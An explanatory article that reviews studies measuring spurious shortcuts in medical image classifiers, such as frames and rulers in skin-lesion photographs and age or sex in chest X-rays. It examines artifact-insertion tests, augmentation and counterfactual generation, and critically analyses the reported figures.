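Rulers moved the scores no more than red circles did, so the averages give no evidence that the network had learned anything about rulers in particular. Without the circles, a reader might have taken the shift of 1 to 2 points as a weak ruler bias.

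These results don't prove that the network ignored rulers, either. In both classes, the largest shift caused by a ruler was about 7 points higher than the largest caused by a circle. Each maximum depends on a single image, though, so the difference could be chance. The directions of the shifts may also have differed. Rulers switched a few predictions from malignant to benign, while circles switched about 1.5% of images from benign to malignant. If the averages are of absolute shifts, a small shift towards "benign" would look the same as a small shift towards "malignant". The paper doesn't report signed means or their standard deviations, which would help to settle this.

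The ruler counts don't clearly indicate which way inserting a ruler should shift a network's predictions. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues cite earlier research linking rulers to benign lesions, but their table shows rulers in 29% of malignant photographs and 21% of benign ones. A network trained on data with such a weak link might not learn to rely much on rulers.

The red circle isn't a perfectly neutral mark. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest that it may have switched some predictions because it resembles the blobs, dots and streaks that doctors look for in malignant lesions. In that case, the circle's effect includes some response to apparent medical evidence, and subtracting it could hide a small ruler bias. (The 1.5% is also the same number as the circles' average shift for benign lesions, so the text may have confused the two measures.)

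The circle is a better control for rulers than for frames, since circles and rulers are both small marks. A round frame that just touches the four sides of a square photograph blacks out the corners, which make up 1 − π/4 of the image, or about 21%. A thin circle might cover 1%. The comparison can't separate the effect of a black frame from the effect of altering a fifth of the image. A better control would have the same shape and size as the frame but a colour that never occurs in the dataset, such as bright green. The gap between 32 and 1.5 points is large enough that some specific response to the frame seems likely, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the shift comes from that response.

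### What else an insertion changes

Ideally, an insertion would change only one thing about a photograph, but the way the artifact was added may also affect the network's prediction.

One possible cause is unfamiliar input. Frames are common in skin image collections, but a pasted frame may not look like a real one. *DermArtifactDB*, a 2026 dataset of labelled artifacts, describes real dark corners as underexposed areas that typically result from the shape of the lens. They can fade gradually into the skin, while a solid black shape with a sharp edge could be unlike anything in the network's training data. Even a realistic frame can be unusual in a photograph from an instrument that never produces frames. Using one fixed frame for every photograph makes the shifts easy to compare, but the result may not apply to thinner or softer frames. *OASIS Generating Synthetic Skin Artifacts* (Sizikova,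 2026) is an example of ongoing research on artifact design.

The inserted object also covers pixels. A ruler or circle placed over a lesion can hide medical evidence. A frame usually leaves the lesion visible but covers the surrounding skin, and Bissoto and colleagues' experiment with blacked-out lesions showed that the margins of these photographs contain information about the diagnosis. Part of the frame's effect could therefore come from what it hid. If a ruler or a patch of gel in the corner was pushing the score towards "benign", covering it would raise the score even if the network ignored frames. A frame-shaped patch of ordinary skin texture could help separate these effects, because it would hide the same pixels without adding black.

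Preprocessing can spread the change to pixels that the artifact doesn't cover. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe using histogram equalization and contrast enhancement, but not whether they applied these steps before or after inserting the artifacts, or whether the classifier received the processed images. The order can matter because histogram equalization, in its simplest form, sets each pixel's brightness according to the share of pixels that are as dark or darker. Suppose that share is 10% for a certain point in the lesion. On a scale from 0 to 255, the point gets a brightness of about 26. If a frame is inserted first and turns 21% of the photograph from light skin to black, the share rises to 31% and the same point gets a brightness of about 79. A network given the processed image would then receive a lighter lesion.

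The researchers used the adaptive version, so the effect would be strongest near the frame and might not reach a lesion in the centre. One way to check is to run the test twice, inserting the frame before preprocessing in one run and after it in the other. If the average shift stayed near 32 points both times, changes in brightness outside the frame could not account for much of it.

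## Repeating the insertion test across artifacts, training data and architectures

In 2020, Mikołajczyk and colleagues found that inserting a black frame switched 197 of 884 predictions, but they tested only one network and one frame. A thinner frame, different training images or another architecture might have changed the result. Two later studies by overlapping teams varied all three, and the number of switched predictions ranged from a few dozen to two-thirds of the test set.

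### Five versions of each artifact

In 2022, Mikołajczyk and colleagues studied classifiers trained partly on synthetic pictures of skin lesions. They ran counterfactual bias insertion (CBI) with 25 artifacts: five frames, five rulers, and five samples each of short, medium and dense hair. They inserted every artifact into each of the 7,530 test photographs, 6,509 of benign lesions and 1,021 of malignant ones. The network was EfficientNet-B2, a fairly small convolutional network.

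The table gives the number of switched predictions for the network trained only on real photographs. The means and the counts in each direction are averages over the five versions of each artifact, and the standard deviation measures how much the versions differed.

| Inserted artifact | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 129 | 119 | 77 | 24 | 104 |
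| Ruler | 81 | 87 | 29 | 76 | 5 |
| Dense hair | 109 | 34 | 118 | 90 | 19 |
| Short hair | 77 | 99 | 38 | 67 | 10 |

For frames, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean. Three of the five frames switched 77 predictions or fewer, so at least one of the others must have switched more than 200 for the average to be 129. Someone who tested only one frame could have concluded either that frames hardly matter or that they matter a lot.

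Thin frames usually switched predictions from malignant to benign, while large frames usually switched them from benign to malignant. The average combines these opposite effects, so it doesn't describe either kind of frame well.

### Counting artifacts in each class

A natural way to predict an artifact's effect is to count how often it occurs in each class. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues did this in 2025 with two measures. The artifact ratio is the share of inspected images in a class that contain the artifact:

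Q(artifact, class) = images in the class with the artifact / images inspected in the class

The class ratio divides the artifact ratio of one class by that of the other:

Q(class) = Q(artifact, malignant) / Q(artifact, benign)

A class ratio near 1 means that the artifact is about equally common in both classes. The researchers labelled 2,000 photographs by hand and combined them with 2,000 from the 2022 study:

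| Artifact | Benign | Malignant | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 5.20% | 26.05% | 5.01 |
| Ruler | 21.09% | 29.30% | 1.39 |
| Hair | 47.88% | 43.40% | 0.91 |
| Other (gel, ink, patches and so on) | 21.29% | 40.90% | 1.92 |
| None | 26.89% | 13.40% | 0.50 |

They chose to test frames and rulers based on this manual inspection. They mention GEBI as another way to find candidate biases but did not use it here, so their results are evidence about the insertion test but not about screening by clustering.

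The ratios depend on who labels the images and what they count as an artifact. The 2022 labels covered vignettes as well as solid frames, and two people labelling the same small subsample agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa above 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) examined all 25,331 photographs in the ISIC 2019 dataset and marked vignetting in 36% and rulers in 14%. No mixture of the two classes in the table could give these figures, since 36% is above both frame ratios and 14% is below both ruler ratios. The two research teams must have used different definitions, or samples that differ in more than the share of malignant lesions.

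### Changing the training images

The 2022 study also shows how the effect of the same inserted frames changes with the training data. The researchers made synthetic lesions with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones. They trained a conditional GAN on both classes, with the class as an input, and separate unconditional GANs on each class. They then labelled the artifacts in 1,000 pictures of each kind:

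| Pictures | Frames, benign | Frames, malignant | Class ratio | Rulers, benign | Rulers, malignant | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 | 4.4 | 211 | 287 | 1.4 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 | 4.3 | 186 | 110 | 0.6 |
| Unconditional GANs | 78 | 381 | 4.9 | 94 | 41 | 0.4 |

Next, they trained the classifier on five different collections and inserted the same five frames:

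| Training images | Mean switches | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 129 | 24 | 104 |
| Real, plus 15,000 malignant from the conditional GAN | 223 | 40 | 183 |
| Real, plus 15,000 malignant from the unconditional GAN | 59 | 22 | 37 |
| Conditional GAN only | 290 | 125 | 165 |
| Unconditional GANs only | 413 | 297 | 116 |

If the labelled samples are representative, adding 15,000 synthetic malignant pictures from either type of GAN raised the class ratio for frames to about 6. But the number of switches rose by more than two-thirds with one type and fell by more than half with the other, so the class ratio can't explain both changes.

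The last row is even harder to predict from the counts. Frames were almost five times as common in the malignant training pictures, but inserting them mostly switched predictions to benign. This is probably because the GANs generated different frames for each class. The synthetic benign pictures had faint vignettes or rectangles a few pixels wide, while the malignant ones had large round frames or strong vignettes. A network could therefore learn that a thin frame indicates a benign lesion and a large one a malignant lesion. The count combines both kinds of frame, so it doesn't show their opposite links to the diagnosis.

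### F1 before and after an insertion

Because the number of switches doesn't depend on the correct diagnosis, both studies also report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of lesions flagged as malignant that really are) and recall (the share of malignant lesions that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of malignant lesions the classifier flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of malignant lesions it misses. The researchers compute F1 on the original photographs and again after inserting the artifact. The F1 difference is the original score minus the score after insertion, so a larger positive difference means the artifact lowered F1 more.

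Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 malignant lesions and raises 100 false alarms. One artifact then changes 170 correct malignant predictions to benign, while another changes 170 correct benign predictions to malignant:

| Situation | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.900 |
| 170 more missed cancers | 730 | 100 | 270 | 0.798 |
| 170 more false alarms | 900 | 270 | 100 | 0.829 |

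Both artifacts switched 170 predictions, but the F1 difference is 10.2 points for the missed cancers and 7.1 for the false alarms. It helps to report both the number of switched predictions and the F1 difference, because an artifact that switched 85 predictions from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong could leave F1 almost unchanged.

### Three architectures

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues tested DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B2 and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits a picture into patches and compares them with one another. They inserted five frames and five rulers into each test photograph and averaged the results. Their percentages imply 7,530 test photographs, the same number as in 2022.

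| Network | Artifact | Predictions switched | F1 before | F1 after | F1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Frame | 25.61% | 88.18 | 51.88 | 36.30 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Frame | 6.70% | 86.56 | 73.81 | 12.76 |
| ViT | Frame | 66.59% | 88.85 | 32.22 | 56.62 |
| DenseNet121 | Ruler | 1.89% | 89.62 | 84.82 | 4.80 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ruler | 2.30% | 87.89 | 76.67 | 11.22 |
| ViT | Ruler | 2.52% | 88.85 | 87.47 | 1.38 |

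Of the switches caused by frames, 99% for DenseNet121, 95% for EfficientNet-B2 and 100% for the ViT were from benign to malignant. The percentages in the 2022 paper are shares of each class, not of the switches, so they aren't comparable with these. With a frame added, the ViT had an F1 of 32. A classifier that called every photograph malignant would have an F1 of 24 if the test set had the same mix of lesions as in 2022.

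Frames affected the ViT most, even though it had the highest F1 of the three on the photographs used for the frame test. In 2022, the researchers suggested that networks with higher F1 scores were generally less vulnerable to inserted artifacts. They had seen that pattern in one architecture trained on different images, and it didn't hold across architectures.

The 2025 paper gives no standard deviations, but the totals limit how much the frames' effects could have differed. If about 6,500 photographs started out as benign, at least four of the five frames must each have switched more than 2,500 of the ViT's predictions. Two frames could have caused all the switches for DenseNet121, and one could have for EfficientNet-B2.

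Inserting rulers switched about 2% of predictions in all three networks, but the drop in F1 varied widely. EfficientNet-B2 lost 11.22 points and the ViT only 1.38, although the ViT had slightly more switches and over 90% of the switches in both networks were from malignant to benign. A rough calculation, again assuming the 2022 mix of lesions, suggests that nearly all of EfficientNet-B2's switches to benign were newly missed cancers, while about half of the ViT's switches to benign corrected false alarms.

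A switch rate of 2% is lower than the rate at which new photographs of the same lesion changed predictions in another study. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, used 2,744 photographs of 385 lesions with small variations in zoom and rotation, and the predicted class changed 7.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the network and dataset were different. But rulers pushed predictions mostly in one direction, and most of the test photographs were benign, so a low overall rate can still mean many switches relative to the number of malignant lesions. For EfficientNet-B2, about 168 predictions switched to benign, equal to roughly one sixth of the number of malignant lesions under the same assumption.

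### Glasses in photographs of faces

The researchers repeated the test with networks that classify faces as male or female. They trained a separate network to detect glasses and used it to label 47,009 training pictures. It detected glasses on 11.19% of the men and 1.44% of the women, a ratio of 7.79. They then added several kinds of glasses to each of 11,649 test pictures.

| Network | Predictions switched | Share of switches from female to male | F1 difference |
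|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 7.80% | 90% | 4.93 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 6.88% | 79% | 4.60 |
| ViT | 2.25% | 89% | 1.21 |

The direction of the effect matches the class ratio here, but its size does not. Glasses have a higher class ratio than frames but did far less damage to DenseNet121 and the ViT. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a face contains plenty of other information about sex.

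The order of the networks also changed. The ViT was the network most affected by frames and least affected by glasses. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks respond mainly to small local patterns, while a ViT compares distant parts of the picture and so is more vulnerable to an artifact that surrounds the picture. This could explain both results, but they also expected it to make the ViT vulnerable to rulers, which reduced its F1 the least. They trained the ViT with a learning rate ten times lower than the others and don't report repeated training runs, so the architecture might not be the cause.

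Other studies also find that architecture affects how much artifacts reduce performance. Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl pasted artifacts onto skin photographs in *Comparison of convolutional neural network architectures for robustness against common artefacts* and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across thresholds. The area fell by 0.030 for ResNet-34, an ordinary classifier, by 0.045 for Faster R-CNN, which locates objects with boxes, and by 0.011 for Mask R-CNN, which also outlines them. The changes were statistically significant only when at least 40% of the test photographs had an added artifact. CBI adds one to every photograph, so the loss it measures can be much larger than in a clinic where frames are rare.

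A different architecture may learn the same shortcut. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans relied mainly on the person's sex. A second architecture did the same, which suggests the shortcut came from the data.

### The same architecture with different results

EfficientNet-B2 appears in both skin lesion studies, so its results should be the easiest to compare. Inserting frames switched an average of 129 of its predictions in the 2022 study and 504 in the 2025 study. Inserting rulers switched an average of 81 and 173, respectively.

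One possible reason is the choice of frames. The 2025 team prepared a set of five frames for testing and six others for training, and neither paper reports running the two test sets on the same network. The result is an average over five frames, so replacing a thin frame that switches almost no predictions with a large one that switches 2,000 would raise the average by about 400.

The gap of 375 is probably too large to come from chance in choosing the frames. The five frames have a standard deviation of 119, so their average has a standard error of about 53. This comparison is rough because five skewed values give a poor estimate of the spread, but it suggests that the 2025 frames were of a different kind or that the network had changed.

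The training did differ:

| Setting | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 20 passes through the data, stopping early if progress stalled | 5 passes |
| Photographs per training step | 32 | 64 |
| F1 on unaltered photographs | 91.99 | 86.56 |

A less accurate network may have more scores near the threshold, so its predictions would switch more easily. The researchers could separate these explanations by running both sets of frames on both networks. Reporting the mean prediction shift would also help.

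Even with the same settings, training may produce different networks. Before any change to the training, DenseNet121 has an F1 on unaltered photographs of 88.18 in the frame results and 89.62 in the ruler results. EfficientNet-B2's two scores also differ. The inserted artifact can't have caused these differences, so the scores probably come from separate training runs.

### Prevalence and direction

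In the 2025 tests, most of the predictions that switched after a ruler was added went from malignant to benign (79% for DenseNet121, 97% for EfficientNet-B2 and 93% for the ViT). This fits the link between rulers and benign lesions that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues cite from earlier research. In their own counts, however, rulers are more common in malignant photographs, with a class ratio of 1.39. If the networks had simply learned that link, adding a ruler should have made lesions look more malignant.

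The rulers may have switched predictions mostly to benign because they covered signs of cancer. In 2022, dense and short hair also switched predictions mostly to benign, although short hair was slightly more common in malignant photographs. This would be expected if any mark across a lesion removed some evidence. More malignant than benign lesions may also have had scores near the threshold, so a disturbance in either direction would mainly switch malignant predictions.

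The overall count may also combine sources that use rulers at different rates. Suppose one clinic contributes 400 malignant and 100 benign photographs, with rulers in 40% of the malignant ones and 50% of the benign ones. Another contributes 100 malignant and 400 benign, with rulers in 10% and 15% respectively. Rulers are more common in benign photographs at both clinics. In the combined data, however, they appear in 34% of malignant photographs and 22% of benign ones, because the clinic that uses more rulers also photographs more cancers. A network that can recognise the clinic from the colours or lighting could learn that a ruler suggests a benign lesion.

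Rulers can also push predictions towards malignant. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) added scale bars from six sources to photographs of the same 107 moles and 23 melanomas. They tested a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. Without a scale bar, it classified 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the bars, this share fell to between 0% (every mole flagged as malignant) and 43.9%. The other two bars caused no significant drop. The network detected about as many melanomas with the bars as without them.

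Prevalence does affect how much networks rely on an artifact when researchers vary only prevalence. Rane and colleagues added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs in a training set, and the networks relied on the lens more as the share increased. In real clinical photographs, prevalence varies together with the artifact's appearance, its position and the source of the picture. A high class ratio is a good reason to test an artifact, but the test may or may not show that it shifts predictions.

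### Random insertions during training

The 2025 study's main proposal is targeted data augmentation, which adds artifacts to training images instead of removing them. Each time the network sees a training photograph, the software adds a frame with probability *p*, whatever the diagnosis. This weakens the link between frames and malignancy. If a share *q* of a class already has frames, the new share is

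q′ = q + p(1 − q)

With *p* = 0.5, the artifact ratio rises from 5.20% to 52.6% for benign lesions and from 26.05% to 63.0% for malignant ones. The class ratio falls from 5.01 to 1.20. At *p* = 1, every photograph has a frame, so frames no longer provide information about the diagnosis.

This provides a check on the insertion test. If the test measures reliance on frames, the number of switches should fall when frames become uninformative in training. It did:

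| Network | No insertions | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1,929 | 68 | 50 | 82 | 74 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 504 | 187 | 310 | 412 | 205 |
| ViT | 5,014 | (187) | 161 | 116 | 87 |

The figure in brackets is probably a mistake. The ViT's row for *p* = 0.25 repeats EfficientNet-B2's number of switches, both F1 scores and the share of switches from benign to malignant (91.66%). Only the share from malignant to benign differs, and at 0.08% it doesn't bring the total to 100%. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, has the same row. The ViT's other results still show a large reduction.

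The researchers report that switches fell by a factor of 38 for DenseNet121, 2.7 for EfficientNet-B2 and 57 for the ViT, with the best value of *p* for each network. At *p* = 0.5, which they recommend as generally the best compromise, the factors are 39, 1.6 and 31. They also write that random insertions reduced switches in every case, but the ViT's switches rose from 189 to 290 with rulers and *p* = 0.75. The ViT had fewer than 40 switches at the neighbouring values of *p*, so results may vary a lot between training runs.

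EfficientNet-B2 shows why a small F1 difference isn't always an improvement:

| Measure | No insertions | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 without added frames | 86.56 | 83.23 | 79.06 | 78.12 | 73.02 |
| F1 with added frames | 73.81 | 78.61 | 73.22 | 78.00 | 72.90 |
| Difference | 12.76 | 4.62 | 5.84 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

At *p* = 1 the difference almost disappears, but only because the network became worse on ordinary photographs. On framed photographs it did no better than the network trained without insertions. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues also define the average of the two F1 scores but don't report it. By that measure, only *p* = 0.25 beats ordinary training, at 80.9 against 80.2. The ViT trained with rulers also lost 8 to 10 points on ordinary photographs, so the paper's description of the increase in errors as "negligible" doesn't hold for every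 network. It fits the face pictures better, where DenseNet121's switches fell from 908 to 236 at *p* = 0.25 with no loss of F1.

The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the artifacts in training and testing resemble each other. The researchers kept the two sets of frames separate, which prevents a network from memorising the test frames. But both sets consist of black shapes pasted over photographs, so a network could learn to ignore pasted shapes with sharp edges and still respond to a real vignette that fades into the skin.

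Testing on real artifacts avoids this problem. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on photographs without dark corners and others on the same photographs with synthetic dark corners added. They tested the networks on 4,124 photographs with real dark corners, half of which showed melanomas. The networks trained with synthetic corners performed better, mainly because they classified more benign lesions correctly. This is good evidence that the benefit of training with synthetic artifacts can carry over to real ones.

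It also makes the insertion test harder to interpret. The network trained without dark corners couldn't have learned a link between them and melanoma, but it still raised more false alarms on photographs that had them. Dark corners may have been unfamiliar to the network, or similar to the dark areas in some melanomas. Random insertions make frames familiar as well as uninformative, so a fall in the number of switches doesn't prove that the network had learned a spurious correlation.

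## Chest X-rays: measuring shifts with generated counterfactual images

A chest X-ray classifier may use a patient's age or sex as a shortcut. Researchers can't test this by pasting the feature onto the image, as they can with a black frame on a photograph, because age and sex affect the bones, heart, lungs and soft tissue throughout the X-ray.

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) use a generator, a network that produces images, to make versions of each X-ray in which the patient has a different age or sex. They test classifiers that detect pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. They run each classifier on every version and measure how much its predictions change. In statistics, "marginalisation" means averaging over the possible values of a variable.

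### How a causal generator changes one factor

The generator comes from Ibrahim, Warr and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Deep Causal Generative Models*. Its users first draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the 2024 graph, age, sex, race and disease all affect the image, and age also affects disease. The generator treats each variable *v* as the result of its causes and a noise term *u*, which stands for everything else about the patient:

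v = f(causes of v, u)

It makes a counterfactual image in three steps:

1. It infers what is specific to the patient (abduction). For the image, this is a compressed code for the features that age, sex and the other variables don't explain.
2. It sets the chosen factor to a new value (action).
3. It recalculates any variables that the factor affects, then produces an image from the old code and the new values (prediction).

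Suppose a graph has an arrow from age to lung volume, and the volume in litres is 6 − 0.02 × age + *u*. A 60-year-old with a volume of 5.0 litres has a *u* of 0.2, so their lungs are slightly larger than is typical at that age. Changing the age to 20 and keeping *u* gives 6 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 5.8 litres, which is also slightly larger than is typical for a 20-year-old.

The result depends on whether the causal graph is right. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, reversed the arrows in a graph for coloured digits, where they knew the true causes. On each test, the causal generator then did about as badly as the worse of two non-causal methods. Nobody knows the full set of causes behind real X-rays, so a similar mistake in an X-ray graph could go unnoticed.

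### Sixteen versions of each patient

Ibrahim and colleagues generate each patient as a man and as a woman at eight ages, from 20 to 90 in steps of ten years. This makes 2 × 8 = 16 versions. If g(x̃ᵢₘ) is the classifier's probability of effusion for version *m* of patient *i*, the averaged prediction is

p̄ᵢ = (1/16) Σₘ g(x̃ᵢₘ)

The variance across versions measures how far the predictions spread around this average. For *N* patients, it is

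variance = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/16) Σₘ (g(x̃ᵢₘ) − p̄ᵢ)²

The flip rate is the share of switched predictions from the black-frame test, averaged over 16 alterations instead of one:

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/16) Σₘ sᵢₘ

Here sᵢₘ is 1 if version *m* gets a different answer from the original X-ray, and 0 otherwise.

Rank stability measures how well patients keep their places in a queue ordered by score. If rᵢ is a patient's position when the original scores determine the order, and r̄ᵢ the position when the averaged predictions do, then

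rank stability = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)² / (N(N² − 1))

A value of 1 means the order stays the same. If the first two of three patients swap places, the value is 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

None of these three formulas uses the correct diagnosis, so a hospital could compute them for unlabelled X-rays. The generator takes effusion as an input, but if that value is missing, it can estimate it from the image.

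Measuring loss does require disease labels. The loss for one version, Lᵢₘ, is −ln of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. Two ways of summarising it are

average loss = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/16) Σₘ Lᵢₘ

worst-case loss = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₘ Lᵢₘ

A milder tail loss averages over the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of each patient's versions. Ibrahim and colleagues also compute the loss of the averaged prediction p̄ᵢ and check whether the averaged predictions are well calibrated. For example, effusion should be present in about 70% of the cases with a prediction of 0.7. These measures need labels too.

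Suppose a patient with an effusion has an original score of 0.60, and four versions score 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | 0.55 |
| Variance | 0.029 |
| Flip rate | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Loss of the averaged prediction | 0.60 |
| Average loss | 0.65 |
| Tail loss (worst half) | 0.92 |
| Worst-case loss | 1.05 |

The averaged prediction matches the prediction for the original X-ray, even though the prediction flips for half the versions. Averaging can therefore hide sensitivity that the flip rate reveals.

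Generated versions may also help with small groups. If only 100 of 1,000 patients are women over 80, an average over real X-rays uses 100 images, while the generator can produce a version of each of the 1,000 patients' X-rays as if the patient were a woman over 80. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the average over generated X-rays has a lower variance if the generator adds little enough noise. The proof assumes that the causal model is correct. If the generator makes the same error on every patient, averaging over more patients won't reduce that error.

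### Classifiers with known biases

To check whether the measures detect bias, Ibrahim and colleagues built classifiers with known amounts of it. They used two large chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert (5,180 test studies) and MIMIC-CXR (28,189 test studies). They balanced the test sets to include as many men as women, with effusion equally common in both sexes and across three age groups. In a third experiment, they trained the classifiers on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR with its natural mix of patients.

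They started from a basic classifier with no added bias and introduced bias in three ways, each at three strengths:

- **Score offset:** They added 0.5, 1 or 2 to the raw score of every female patient before converting it to a probability.
- **Sex bias in training:** They removed 80%, 90% or 95% of the men with effusion and of the women without it, so that sex predicted the diagnosis.
- **Age bias in training:** They removed mostly younger patients with effusion and older patients without it. At the highest strength, a healthy patient at 0.8 on an age scale from 0 to 1 had a 76% chance of removal, compared with 19% for a patient of the same age with effusion.

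The offset is the easiest bias to detect because it depends on the recorded sex and not the image, so the measures could register it even if the generator failed to make a man's X-ray look like a woman's. Comparing the AUCs for men and women, a common fairness check, can miss the offset because it doesn't change the order of patients within each sex and so leaves both AUCs the same.

### Average loss rose more consistently than ordinary loss

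Each type of bias has three steps of increasing strength, starting from the basic classifier, for nine steps in total. A good measure should rise at every step. The table gives the losses on CheXpert, averaged over three repetitions.

| Classifier | Ordinary loss | Average loss | Tail loss (worst 10%) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.444 | 0.594 | 1.549 | 1.852 |
| Offset 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.724 | 1.597 | 1.845 |
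| Offset 1 | 0.443 | 0.771 | 1.699 | 1.962 |
| Offset 2 | 0.502 | 0.919 | 1.716 | 1.997 |
| Sex 0.80 | 0.453 | 0.687 | 1.991 | 1.390 |
| Sex 0.90 | 0.452 | 0.699 | 1.968 | 2.338 |
| Sex 0.95 | 0.443 | 0.699 | 1.982 | 2.361 |
| Age 0.80 | 0.494 | 0.750 | 1.817 | 2.111 |
| Age 0.90 | 0.509 | 0.754 | 2.007 | 2.340 |
| Age 0.95 | 0.512 | 0.758 | 2.495 | 2.893 |
| Steps with a rise (of 9) | 6.33 | 8.66 | 8.00 | 7.33 |

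Averaged over three repetitions, ordinary loss on the real X-rays rose in 6.33 of the nine steps, and average loss over the generated versions rose in 8.66. The advantage was smaller when the researchers trained and tested on MIMIC-CXR, where ordinary loss rose in 7.00 steps and the best counterfactual loss in 8.33.

These counts show only whether a loss rose, not by how much. With age bias, the average loss rose from 0.594 to 0.750 at the first step but by only 0.004 at each of the next two. So the average loss separated the biased classifiers from the basic one much better than it separated different strengths of bias.

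The classifier with the strongest sex bias had almost the same ordinary loss as the basic one, 0.443 against 0.444. Ordinary loss may not have reflected the bias, but the classifier may instead have relied on sex only a little, despite the strong link between sex and disease in its training data. The test set had equal disease rates in men and women, so a classifier that relied heavily on sex should have made more mistakes there.

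The table's worst-case loss of 1.390 for the sex bias of 0.80 can't be right, because the tail loss there is 1.991. The worst-case loss counts only the worst version of each patient, so it can't be lower than the tail loss, which is an average that also includes better versions. The neighbouring values of 2.338 and 2.361 suggest a misprint. The correct value must be at least 1.991, so the worst-case loss would rise from 1.852 at the first step of sex bias instead of falling.

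### A flip rate needs a reference point

The next table gives results for classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR.

| Classifier | Variance | Flip rate | Rank stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.0198 | 0.143 | 0.920 |
| Offset 1 | 0.0359 | 0.188 | 0.907 |
| Offset 2 | 0.0502 | 0.243 | 0.847 |
| Sex 0.80 | 0.0270 | 0.146 | 0.916 |
| Sex 0.95 | 0.0284 | 0.158 | 0.903 |
| Age 0.90 | 0.0308 | 0.170 | 0.916 |
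| Age 0.95 | 0.0314 | 0.174 | 0.901 |

The basic classifier has a flip rate of 0.143, so on average it classifies 2.3 of each patient's 16 versions differently from the original. Removing 80% of the men with effusion and the women without it from the training data raised the rate by only 0.003. A flip rate of 0.146 from a single classifier therefore wouldn't show whether its training data had been heavily biased.

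(An appendix to the paper gives the basic classifier's variance as 0.0358 instead of 0.0198. That is also its value in the experiment that used MIMIC-CXR for both training and testing, so it is probably a copying error.)

The basic classifier's predictions could have flipped for several reasons. Although no bias was added to its training data, it may have learned a link between age and effusion from that data. In CheXpert, patients with effusion average 63.1 years old, and those without it average 58.7. The generated images may also differ from the images the classifier was trained on, or the generator may have altered the signs of effusion.

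The variance also depends on the test images. The basic classifier trained on CheXpert had a variance of 0.0396 on CheXpert, twice its value on MIMIC-CXR. A reference point should therefore come from the same test set as the variance it is compared with.

A useful control would be to generate each patient's X-ray with their own age and sex. Any flipped predictions would then come from the generator, since nothing else has changed. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* describes a similar check, called composition, which measures how much the image itself changes.

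One of the 16 versions generated for a 52-year-old man shows a man aged 50, which is almost such a control, but Ibrahim and colleagues don't report separate flip rates for near-copies like this one.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer reference point. The researchers changed the view, the direction from which the machine takes the X-ray. Staff often use one view for patients lying down and another for patients standing up, so a classifier can learn to use the view as a shortcut for detecting illness. The researchers trained effusion classifiers at ten levels of correlation between view and effusion, then generated a version of each test X-ray in the other view.

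Predictions changed in 11% of cases at the lowest level and 47% at the highest. As a control, the researchers flipped, shifted and recoloured the original X-rays without a generator. The rate of changed predictions then stayed flat across the ten levels, which rules out a general increase in sensitivity to altered images as the cause. The control doesn't measure generator error, but the same generator made the images at every level, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the rise.

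Even the 11% isn't a pure baseline. At the level Xing and colleagues describe as having no bias, 9.9% of X-rays in one view showed effusion, compared with 17.9% in the other, so a classifier could still learn something from the view. At the highest level, the shares were 0.6% and 81.0%.

### Generator errors can look like bias

Suppose a classifier detects effusion perfectly and ignores sex. If the generator accidentally adds or removes an effusion in 19% of images when it changes the patient's sex, 19% of its predictions will flip. The classifier has correctly responded to a change in the disease, but the test counts these flips as sensitivity to sex.

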